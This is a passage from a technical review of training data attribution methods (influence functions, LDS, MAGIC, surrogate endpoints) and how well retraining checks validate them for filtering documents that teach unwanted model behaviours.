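LDS also discards the size of the effect, since multiplying every score by a hundred leaves the rankings unchanged. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that predictions using common approximations of the Hessian, including EK-FAC, can correlate well with measured changes but be wrong in scale by a large factor. To predict how much dangerous answers will fall, the company would also have to plot measured changes against predicted ones and estimate the slope. It can do this using the models it has already retrained.

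Some behaviours do not fit the test. In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) trace a single concept in a generated image, such as a cartoon character, to the training data separately from the drawing style. They consider the standard LDS inapplicable to this task and instead check whether the top-ranked training images contain the concept. This is easier to measure, but an image can contain a concept without having caused the model to learn it.

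### Interactions between documents

In the earlier example, a model can give the dangerous recipe only if it has learned both the ingredients and the procedure. Suppose two groups of documents, A1 and A2, each list the ingredients, and two others, B1 and B2, each describe the procedure. Four of the six ways to train on exactly two groups then produce the behaviour.

| Groups in the training data | Can the model give the recipe? |
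|---|---|
| A1, A2 | No |
| B1, B2 | No |
| A1, B1 | Yes |
| A1, B2 | Yes |
| A2, B1 | Yes |
| A2, B2 | Yes |

Each group appears in three of the six subsets, and two of those three produce the behaviour, so a fair method gives all four groups the same score. Every row then has the same predicted sum. Other scores don't solve the problem, because the scores of A1 + A2 and B1 + B2 add up to the same total as those of A1 + B1 and A2 + B2. The two failing subsets therefore cannot both have lower sums than all the successful ones.

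The example comes from Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. They prove more generally that when scores are computed once and then added up, a document's contribution is the same whatever else is in the data, no matter how sophisticated the scoring method.

The LDS can be high even in such a case. In a large dataset, a random half contains anywhere from none to all four of the groups. Subsets with more of the groups are more likely to include at least one of each kind, so equal scores for the four groups correlate with the behaviour at about 0.76 if nothing else affects it. Many researchers would consider that a good result. Yet the same scores imply that removing A1 and A2 has the same effect as removing A1 and B1, although the first removal eliminates the behaviour and the second leaves it intact.

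It is less clear how often interactions matter this much outside constructed examples. Heidari and colleagues fitted several models to the results of fine-tuning Qwen2-7B, an open language model, on different subsets of facts about sport and music. An additive model explained 58% of the variance in unseen results, and their best single model with interactions explained 67%. These percentages varied between splits of the data by nearly as much as the difference between them. For that task, adding up effects was a reasonable approximation that left room for improvement.

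### Thresholds and the scale of measurement

Effects can also fail to add up because a behaviour has a threshold. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) consider a model that answers correctly once its training data contain more than half of the relevant documents. When the data contain well over half, removing a single document has almost no effect, as with the articles on Marie Curie's birthplace. They prove that a group's effect can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group.

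Such a behaviour can look additive if it is measured in log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a behaviour with probability p. If the log-odds start at 6 and removing each of three groups lowers them by 3, the effects add up perfectly on that scale, but the probability goes from 99.8% to 95%, then to 50%, then to 5%. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why additive predictions work well in studies of image classifiers, which usually measure a margin similar to log-odds. Vary and colleagues also use log-odds for their two classification tasks. A safety team that finds a good LDS for log-odds must still check the conversion to a rate.

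A low LDS may mean that the scores are bad, or that no additive scores could do well. The direct way to tell is to fit the best additive model to retraining results, but TRAK's authors estimate that this may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the error of the best additive model without fitting it. They train on pairs of random subsets that overlap more than chance would produce, multiply the two outputs, and average over pairs. If ρ measures the extra overlap, from 0 for independent subsets to 1 for identical ones, the average equals

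h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

where B₀ is the squared average output, B₁ is the variance that an additive model can explain, and the later terms come from interactions between two or more documents. Measuring h at a few values of ρ and fitting a curve separates the terms. The number of training runs depends on the precision required and not on the number of documents.

Additive scores can then reach a Pearson correlation of at most the square root of B₁'s share of the total variance (everything except B₀). If interactions account for half the variance, the limit is 0.71, and scores that reach 0.65 are nearly as good as additive scores can be.

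In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, almost half of 1,000 test examples had an interaction share below 10%. But they divided by a total that includes B₀, so a model that is confidently right regardless of its training data will appear to fit an additive model well, and they did find the best fits where models were confidently right or wrong. Anyone using their method to judge an LDS should leave B₀ out of the total.

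### Random subsets and targeted removals

Safety teams remove the documents they suspect, and random removal hardly ever produces a similar subset. A random half of the health-advice company's data omits about 500 of the 1,000 suspect examples, and in 100 draws the number will nearly always be between 450 and 550. Each draw also omits about 9,500 of the examples the company intends to keep. The test can therefore show that the scores predict how the effect of losing 480 suspect examples differs from the effect of losing 520. Predicting the effect of losing all 1,000 is an extrapolation, and it is safe only if the effects keep adding up far outside the tested range.

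A score can have a high LDS and still miss the documents that teach a behaviour, most likely because those documents are redundant. Suppose 20 documents in a large dataset teach a behaviour and any three of them are enough. A random half of the dataset contains fewer than three of the 20 about once in 5,000 draws, so in a test with 100 subsets every retrained model will almost certainly show the behaviour. The LDS will then reflect whatever small differences other documents cause, and it may be high. Removing all 20 would eliminate the behaviour, but the test doesn't measure whether the scores can find them.

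Heidari and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of prediction. They trained small language models to carry out chains of three additions, such as 2 + 4 + 7 + 3, after learning each step separately. The training data came in 24 groups, and for two of the steps in each chain, three interchangeable groups taught the same step. They fitted several predictive models to the results of training on 1,024 subsets, and tested the predictions on unseen subsets and on the removal of every group that taught one of the necessary steps. Lower values are better in both columns of the table, but the columns use different units.

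| Model fitted to the retraining results | Error on unseen subsets | Error on the targeted removal |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.67 | 2.74 |
| With interactions between pairs | 0.35 | 2.13 |
| With interactions up to triples | 0.34 | 3.87 |
| With a sparse selection of interactions up to triples | 0.27 | 6.29 |
| Tensor train, which allows interactions of any size | 0.07 | 1.40 |

The sparse model had less than half the additive model's error on unseen subsets but more than twice its error on the targeted removal. Someone choosing between them by accuracy on unseen subsets would have picked the worse one for filtering. The tensor train was best at both, but its advantage over the additive model was much smaller on the targeted removal. Since the researchers designed the task to contain strong interactions, the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary training data. The reversal still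 shows that accuracy on one kind of subset does not guarantee accuracy on the other.

A team can keep most of the LDS procedure and change how it draws the subsets. Some subsets could omit entire sources or topics, and others could omit most or all of the highest-ranked documents, with random removals of the same size for comparison. The number of documents removed should be close to what the team would remove in practice. Smaller removals usually produce smaller effects, so this test may need more seeds than a test on random halves. The team can estimate how many from the variance between runs on the same subset.

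## What retraining checks have found

In published retraining checks on language models of similar size, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranges from about zero to above 0.99. Better methods explain some of this range. Much of the rest comes from how much data the researchers removed, how much training they tried to explain, and whether they fixed the random seed.

### Early failures and the replies to them

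In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported that influence estimates in deep networks could disagree with leave-one-out retraining and were sensitive to the network's depth, its regularisation and the choice of query. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) reviews the replies. Jacob Epifano and colleagues blamed part of the problem on the design of the tests, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues traced much of it to seed noise. In 2019, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues had found that influence functions rank the effects of removing groups of training examples well but can be far wrong about the size of those effects, an error that LDS does not detect.

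Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly do not work on these models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In one test, each training sentence expressed one of five emotions, and a method succeeded if its top-ranked example expressed the same emotion as the query. On Llama 2, three gradient-based methods succeeded 27% to 33% of the time, while comparing the model's internal activations succeeded 88.5% of the time. The paper gives three causes: errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the possibility that changes in parameters are a poor measure of changes in behaviour.

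The emotion test assumes, plausibly, that a model's answer about a sad sentence depends most on other sad sentences, but only retraining could confirm this. Results of this kind also vary with the dataset. Comparing activations did best in nearly all of the 2024 tests, but Yu and colleagues found it weak throughout their tests on invented facts.

Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its gradient is

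∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

The factor 1 − p shrinks the contribution of any token that the model already predicts confidently. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.01, so the token that states a well-learned fact adds almost nothing to the document's score. Yu and colleagues dropped the factor, removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing benchmark of facts, and retrained with eight seeds. When they removed the most documents, the drop in factual accuracy rose from 8% to 40% for TRAK. It rose from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, for which they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Some of the earlier poor results may therefore be due more to the choice of loss than to a general failure of gradient-based attribution.

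### More accurate Hessians

Errors in the inverse Hessian are easiest to study in networks small enough for an exact calculation. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each only 8 pixels wide. For every setting they measured LDS with 100 random halves of the data and 50 seeds per half, about 5,000 training runs in all. They compared five versions of the influence function, in order of increasing simplification:

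- the exact Hessian
- the Gauss-Newton Hessian
- the Gauss-Newton Hessian without the terms that link different layers
- EK-FAC
- K-FAC, which lacks EK-FAC's correction to the scale

LDS generally fell in the same order, though the first two were close. The result could have been different, because computing a formula more exactly does not necessarily improve its predictions when its assumptions fail.

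The most harmful simplification depended on the length of training. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version accounted for 72% of the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC. After 1,000 passes, it accounted for only 5%, while dropping the links between layers accounted for 47%. LDS was also lower in deeper networks for every version. Large language models have many layers and stop training before they reach a minimum, so both losses could matter for them, but the largest model in these experiments was a simple digit classifier.

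Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found a way to improve on EK-FAC without computing the exact Hessian. The influence function needs the vector x that solves (G + λI)x = ∇f, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, λ the damping and ∇f the query gradient. Their method, ASTRA, repeats the update

x ← x − α (P + λI)⁻¹ [(G + λI)x − ∇f]

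where P is EK-FAC's approximation of G and α is a step size. The square bracket measures how far x still is from solving the equation. Starting from x = 0 with α = 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it. Older solvers lack the factor containing P and can need thousands of steps, whereas ASTRA needed hundreds.

ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when Wang and colleagues averaged its attribution scores over several trained models. On a convolutional network, a type designed for images, ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues also found that good scores depend on directions in which the loss surface is nearly flat. Stopping an iterative solver early suppresses those directions, as heavy damping does. A poor result may therefore come from a badly tuned solver.

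### Pretraining without a construction or a fact

Most of these tests concern images or fine-tuning. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, instead pretrained pairs of GPT-2-type language models. One model in each pair was trained on the whole corpus, and the other on the corpus without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact. The researchers took the test questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence methods, applied to that model, ranked the removed sentences highly.

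The grammar test used pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model was right if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Removing sentences with words that normally need a negation, such as "anymore", from the largest corpus (5.6 billion tokens) lowered accuracy on those words from 86% to 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Facts were harder to remove. The researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model got about 660 right, and the filtered model still got about 400 of those right. The obvious supporting sentences were therefore unnecessary for most of the facts that the full model got right.

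The researchers compared three influence methods that treat the Hessian differently. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from the gradients of the training documents and queries, and the third approximates it with K-FAC. Each method ranked sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct answer and on an incorrect one. The table gives the highest share of removed sentences in any method's top ten.

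| What the researchers removed | Removed sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" and similar sentences | 86% |
| Certain questions, and words that need a negation | Up to 51% |
| "Himself", "herself" and similar pronouns | 30% |
| Facts, in a corpus of openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words, found the removed pronoun sentences every time. It matched the best influence method on the questions and did worse on everything else. Of the three influence methods, K-FAC was best for grammar and TrackStar was best for facts.

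A low percentage here could mean that the method ranked irrelevant sentences highly, or that the model also learned the construction from sentences outside the removed group. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun but shows that "boy" goes with "his". Many of the sentences counted as misses were of this kind. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten in Wikipedia mentioned only one half of the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without these other sentences, so they could not tell the two explanations apart. They also used a single seed.

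Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test attribution scores in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they retrained the models without the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that did not directly contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus. As controls, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of the same lengths and similar word frequencies, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. For the five phenomena with enough direct examples, they also ran a comparison that removed 60,000 of those. In total, they retrained 250 models.

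Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random ones for every phenomenon in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It also exceeded the loss from removing the BM25 selections or the direct examples. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points.

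This is good evidence that scores from the end of pretraining can identify a group of documents that matters to a behaviour, even when those documents don't look like it. However, the largest losses generally came from phenomena that the original models had not learned well, including one on which they scored only 31%, below chance. The experiment also compared the chosen group with other groups without checking a predicted loss against the measured one. A developer could therefore rely on such a result to choose what to filter, but not to predict how far a behaviour will fall.

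### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid the assumption that training has reached a minimum by treating the whole training run as one long formula. Give each training example i a weight wᵢ, which multiplies its loss whenever it comes up. With the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, the weights determine every update, and therefore the final behaviour f(w). The chain rule, applied backwards from the last update to the first, gives the exact derivative of f with respect to every weight. Removing a set S of examples changes their weights from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is

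f(without S) − f(with S) ≈ −Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ

where the sum runs over the examples in S and the derivatives are those at w = 1. In the earlier toy example, training stopped 60% of the way to the mean. The derivative predicts that removing the point at 14 will shift the result by −0.6 × 0.9 = −0.54, and the true shift is −0.6. The remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation alone.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method, MAGIC, by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining with the same starting point and data order. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes from retraining, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders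 of magnitude.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 300 retrained models for each removal size. ResNet-9 had an LDS of 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. A language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories, had scores of 0.995 and 0.996, respectively.

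MAGIC's backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each query requires a separate pass. If a developer has already chosen which documents to remove, retraining once without them, using the same seed, takes less compute and measures the effect directly. MAGIC is useful for choosing the documents. Chen and colleagues used fewer backward passes by running them on combinations of queries and estimating the results for individual queries, but accuracy fell sharply. With 50 backward passes for 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, the LDS was 0.34 for ResNet-9 and 0.39 for the language model.

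Methods that approximate the training run instead of differentiating it exactly give results in between. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of leaving one example out of a single update and then continuing the same run. Earlier methods of this type assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter using a record of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW roughly doubled the correlation with retraining in the language models, to 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.28 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B, with the lower values at higher learning rates. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, so a straight-line approximation is less accurate at every step, and the errors accumulate over training.

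### Learning arithmetic from scratch

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on pretraining. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of worked examples, single-operation facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", procedures in words, and short programs. They trained the models on problems that multiply and then add, and tested them on 200 problems that add and then multiply.

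Over the full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards, which compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵², and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Capping the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from 12 subsets, so the 95% range runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. The test rules out a near-perfect LDS for the full run, but not a moderately good one.

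Short windows of training gave very different results. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, which solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the problems. They trained each for 100 more steps on new text and attributed only those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of the windows and 0.86 in the other, when the skill was first appearing. It was 0.995 and 0.996 in two further windows, from smaller models that began arithmetic only after pretraining on other text. A simpler method that multiplies gradients from a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same retrained models.

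In a separate experiment, the researchers removed whole families. They continued training the larger model from the point where the skill was appearing, for eight passes over 25,600 blocks of text, and left out 3,200 blocks chosen either from one family or at random. They ran each version with three seeds.

| Removed blocks | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single-operation facts | 126 |
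| Programs | 139 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Random selection | 148 |

The scores had suggested the same order. Worked examples and single-operation facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of the most helpful 5% of blocks. But they were just as common among the most harmful 5%, so the scores indicated which families mattered, but not that they helped overall. With only four families, a random ranking would match the measured order one time in 24. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so training without them may have weakened the model's handling of the format as well as its arithmetic.

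### Why near-perfect and weak results coexist

The highest correlations come from calculations that follow the actual updates of a run. EK-FAC and TRAK use only the trained model, so they have to estimate from the shape of the loss surface how removing a document would have changed thousands of earlier steps. The near-perfect results also come from small removals, usually 1% of the data, whose effects are close to linear. MAGIC's accuracy declined as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. Its LDS of 0.96 for removing 1% therefore doesn't show that it would do equally well on the random halves that Hong and colleagues used.

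Longer training weakens exact methods because two runs that differ by a few documents drift apart. In the smaller arithmetic model, windows with large batches reached an LDS of 0.90 to 0.99, but a window of 400 steps scored −0.08. The derivative grew by 0.45% per step, or about a factor of six over 400 steps, which is too little to explain the drop by itself. The longer windows also used smaller batches, so the drop could come from window length, batch size or both. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and standard training often doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and attributing only what follows, but documents used in those early steps then receive no score.

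Fixing the seed removes the noise that limits other tests. The noise estimates for CIFAR-10 given earlier imply that if researchers removed a random 1% of the images and trained each model with one fresh seed, even perfect predictions of the average effect would score only about 0.11. With a fixed seed, a score of 0.96 is possible. But the prediction then applies to only one run and may not hold for another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09.

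Averaging scores over many runs would recover the average effect, as Ilyas and Engstrom point out. If scores from two seeds correlate at 0.09, the top of that range, the earlier formula for noisy scores gives a noise ratio of about 10. Scores from one run would then correlate with the average effect at about 0.30, and reaching 0.90 would take about 43 runs, each with its own backward pass. The pattern across families reappeared in the other runs, probably because it averages over thousands of blocks. For a developer who will retrain with new seeds, scores for whole sources are therefore safer to act on than scores for single documents.

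The fixed-seed effect is the right target for someone investigating an existing model, because they want to know about that model's own training run. It can also be right for a developer who repeats a short fine-tuning stage. The health-advice company, for example, could give the 1,000 suspect examples zero weight, keep the seed and the data order, and release the resulting model. But the company would be predicting the effect of a targeted removal of 5% of the data, and the near-perfect scores come from random removals.

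### Where checks exist and where they do not

The table brings together the main results. "Random" means that researchers removed documents without regard to their scores.

| Study | Model and training | Intervention | Behaviour | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Small networks, from scratch | Random half, fresh seeds | Classifying digits | LDS rises with the accuracy of the Hessian |
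| Wang and colleagues | Several types of network | Random subsets | Outputs on test examples | LDS about 0.5, or 0.6 with averaging |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning with LoRA | Random 1%, fixed seed | Loss on exam questions | LDS 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9, from scratch | Random 1% or 5%, fixed seed | Loss on test images | LDS 0.91 or 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | 92 million parameters, fine-tuning | Random 1% or 5%, fixed seed | Loss on the next token | LDS 0.995 or 0.996 |
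| Deng and colleagues | GPT-2, continued pretraining | One example in one update, fixed run | Loss on test text | Correlation 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | One example in one update, fixed run | Loss on test text | Correlation 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Lee and colleagues | 152 million parameters, 100 steps of pretraining | Random subsets, same checkpoint | Loss on arithmetic | LDS 0.86 to 0.99 |
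| Lee and colleagues | 86 million parameters, full pretraining | Random subsets | Loss on arithmetic | LDS 0.17 to 0.22 |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium, full pretraining | All sentences with a construction or fact | Grammar and facts | 26% to 86% of the top ten came from the removed text |
| Dai and colleagues | 67 million parameters, full pretraining | 60,000 high-scoring sentences | Grammar | Median loss 12 points greater than for random removal |

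The largest model in the table has 2 billion parameters, and it was only fine-tuned with LoRA. The largest model pretrained from scratch for these checks is GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million. Lee and colleagues report the only LDS for a full pretraining run of a language model, and their result was inconclusive. The two studies that removed targeted text from pretraining tested whether the scores found the right documents, but not whether they predicted the size of the effect.

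The checks also cover a narrow range of behaviours. Every language-model check in the table uses the loss on a given text or a choice between given answers. None measures how often a model does something in its free-form answers, which is what the health-advice company needs to predict. For reinforcement learning, *RL-IF* (2026) reports LDS tests on two simulated walking robots, over two rounds of training, but none on language models.

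The evidence is also less varied than one might expect from the number of papers, because many of them use the same small task. Ilyas and Engstrom, Deng and colleagues, and Vary and colleagues all trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes its LDS using existing public results from retraining on 100 subsets of that text. Another good score on this task adds little evidence about other models or behaviours.

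## Testing a proxy within one setting

A developer who cannot afford to retrain a large model without the suspect documents can retrain a small one without them instead. To find out whether the small model's result can stand in for the large one's, researchers need cases in which they have measured both. Medical statisticians first worked out how to test a surrogate endpoint with data from a single trial. In attribution, the equivalent of a single trial is one setting with a fixed pair of model sizes, both small enough to retrain many times. The smaller model's outcome is the surrogate, and the larger model's is the true endpoint.

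### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate by the conclusion that one may draw from it. A measurement qualifies if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint, his main condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

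Among patients with the same blood pressure, those who took the drug must have the same risk of stroke as those who did not. If the drug also prevents strokes by stopping blood clots, treated patients will have fewer strokes than untreated patients with the same blood pressure, so the condition fails.

Prentice also requires that the surrogate predict the true endpoint and that the drug's effects on the surrogate not cancel out. They would cancel if the drug raised blood pressure in some patients and lowered it in others, leaving the average risk of stroke unchanged.

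With Z = 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, three regressions test most of this:

S = μ₁ + αZ + error

T = μ₂ + βZ + error

T = μ₃ + β′Z + γS + error

Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, lists tests of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint (β), whether it affects the surrogate (α), and whether the surrogate predicts the true endpoint. The main condition is that β′, the treatment's coefficient once the surrogate is in the regression, is zero. Molenberghs (2002) notes that, strictly, such conditions match Prentice's definition only when both endpoints are binary.

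The main condition is hard to meet. Prentice considered a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer, in trials comparing screening programmes. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying from the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women die at the same rate after the diagnosis. A surrogate is valid only for the treatments compared. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for drugs that lower it, but probably not for drugs that lower cholesterol.

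### The condition applied to two model sizes

In attribution, Z indicates whether researchers removed the suspect documents. Prentice's condition then requires that, once we know the small model's result, knowing which data they removed does not improve our prediction of the larger model's result.

A patient's blood pressure and risk of stroke belong to the same person, but a small and a large model come from separate training runs, so researchers have to decide which runs to pair. If two paired runs share only the decision to keep or remove the documents, the small model's result cannot help predict the large model's, either among runs that keep the documents or among runs that remove them. Adjusting for the small model's result then explains none of the effect of removal on the large model. It is better to train both models in a pair on the same random half of the other data. A team that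 has computed LDS at two model sizes, using the same subsets, already has such pairs.

Suppose the health-advice company's suspect examples are either short tips that state a dangerous dose outright or long case histories that only imply one. Both models learn from the tips, but only the larger model learns from the case histories. The company draws two random halves of its other data, A and B, and trains both models on each half, with and without the suspect examples. The table gives invented rates of dangerous answers, averaged over enough seeds that noise can be ignored.

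| Removed | Small model, half A | Small model, half B | Larger model, half A | Larger model, half B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Tips | 2% | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Case histories | 4% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| Both | 2% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Removing both kinds lowers the small model's average rate by two points and the larger model's by five. The small model fails Prentice's condition as a proxy for the larger one, even though their rates correlate at 0.92 across the four pairs of models in the first and last rows. When the small model's rate is 4%, the larger model's is 7% if the company kept the suspect examples and 4% if it removed them. In the third regression, β′ is −3, which is the effect of the case histories.

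The small model passes if the company removes only the tips. When its rate is 4%, the larger model's rate is 7% with or without the tips. So the small model can be a valid surrogate for one removal but not another, even when the dataset and behaviour are the same.

Taking more measurements of the small model may help. In *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) observe that Prentice's condition rules out both direct effects of the treatment and effects through an unmeasured variable. They add that the condition is more plausible for a set of relevant measurements than for a single one. For example, the small model might assign a higher probability to dangerous doses after training on the case histories, even if it never states one.

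The condition can hold trivially when a measurement reveals which data the company removed. For example, if the small model can recite the case histories only when it has trained on them, its recitation shows exactly whether they were removed. No two pairs then have the same surrogate value but different data. Passing the test is informative only if the small model sometimes gives the same result with and without the documents.

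A team can run a similar test on attribution scores with the models it already retrained to compute LDS. It regresses each model's measured output on the summed scores for its training subset and the number of suspect documents in that subset. If the number of suspect documents still helps predict the output given the summed scores, the scores overstate or understate the effect of those documents compared with the rest. The test needs targeted subsets, like those suggested earlier, that omit most or all of the suspect documents.

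### The proportion of the effect explained

A surrogate that fails Prentice's condition may still capture most of a treatment's effect. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed measuring how much:

proportion explained = 1 − β′/β

Here β is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint, and β′ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. In the table, the small model explains 1 − 3/5 = 40% of the effect of removing both kinds of example, all of the effect of removing the tips alone, and none of the effect of removing the case histories alone.

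This quantity can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so it is not a true proportion. In a linear regression β′ = β − γα, so it equals γα/β, the effect predicted through the surrogate divided by the total effect. Suppose the tips also contained warnings that only the larger model learns, and losing them raises its rate by one point. Removing the tips would then lower the small model's rate by two points and the larger model's by one, and the proportion would be 200%. If losing the warnings added three points instead, removing the tips would improve the small model but make the larger one worse, which is the surrogate paradox, and the proportion would be −200%. *A new proportion measure of the treatment effect* states that most measures of this kind often fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

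Imprecision is a more common problem. Freedman and colleagues tested cholesterol as a surrogate for heart disease, using a trial that gave 3,806 men either a cholesterol-lowering drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. The drug lowered the log-odds of a heart attack or death from heart disease by 0.261. After adjustment for cholesterol at one year, the reduction was 0.131. Cholesterol therefore explained an estimated 50% of the effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%. The adjusted effect was not significantly different from zero, which is consistent with Prentice's condition, but with an interval this wide it is only weak evidence that the condition holds.

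The interval is so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated how likely a trial is to show that a surrogate explains much of the effect when it actually explains the whole effect, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates. If the effect is two standard errors, the trial has a 39% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of it. At four standard errors, the chance is 92%. The chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters is 25% at four standard errors and 73% at eight.

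Few prevention trials find effects that large relative to their standard errors, but researchers who retrain models can shrink the standard error by adding runs. Suppose removing some documents lowers the larger model's rate by two points, and the rate varies across runs with a standard deviation of one point. With eight runs that include the documents and eight that don't, the effect is four standard errors. Reaching eight standard errors takes 32 runs of each kind.

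Noise in a surrogate makes it seem to explain less of the effect than it does. Cholesterol varies from day to day, and Freedman and colleagues point out that adjusting for a single reading would leave some of the treatment effect unexplained even if Prentice's condition were true. Seed noise in the small model causes the same problem. For a perfect surrogate, the measured proportion of the effect explained is 1/(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of seeds and λ is the ratio of noise to signal from the LDS tests. At the value of λ that Vary and colleagues found for CIFAR-10, a perfect small-model surrogate would seem to explain 23% of the effect with one seed, 59% with five and 85% with twenty. Adding more pairs does not remove this error, but extra seeds for the small model reduce it, and those runs take the least compute.

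The proportion explained also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log-odds and 73% of the same effect measured as excess odds. A team should therefore choose the scale on which it will base its decision, such as the rate of dangerous answers, before computing the proportion.

### Principal surrogacy

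Prentice's test compares different patients. Someone whose blood pressure is 140 on the drug might have had 160 without it, and is probably sicker than someone who has 140 without the drug. In the table, the two pairs with a small-model rate of 4% likewise come from different halves of the data. Suppose half B also contains unrelated text that adds three points to the larger model's rate but doesn't affect the small model's. The larger model's rates in half B are then 12% with the suspect examples and 7% with both kinds removed. The larger model's rate is now 7% in both pairs where the small model's is 4%, so the small model passes the test and explains 100% of the effect. Yet removing the suspect examples has the same effects as before, and the small model still doesn't reflect the effect of the case histories.

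In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed comparing treated and untreated patients who have the same pair of potential surrogate values, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it. This pair does not depend on which treatment the patient receives, so it can define groups in the same way as age or sex. Within such a group, called a principal stratum, randomisation makes the comparison fair.

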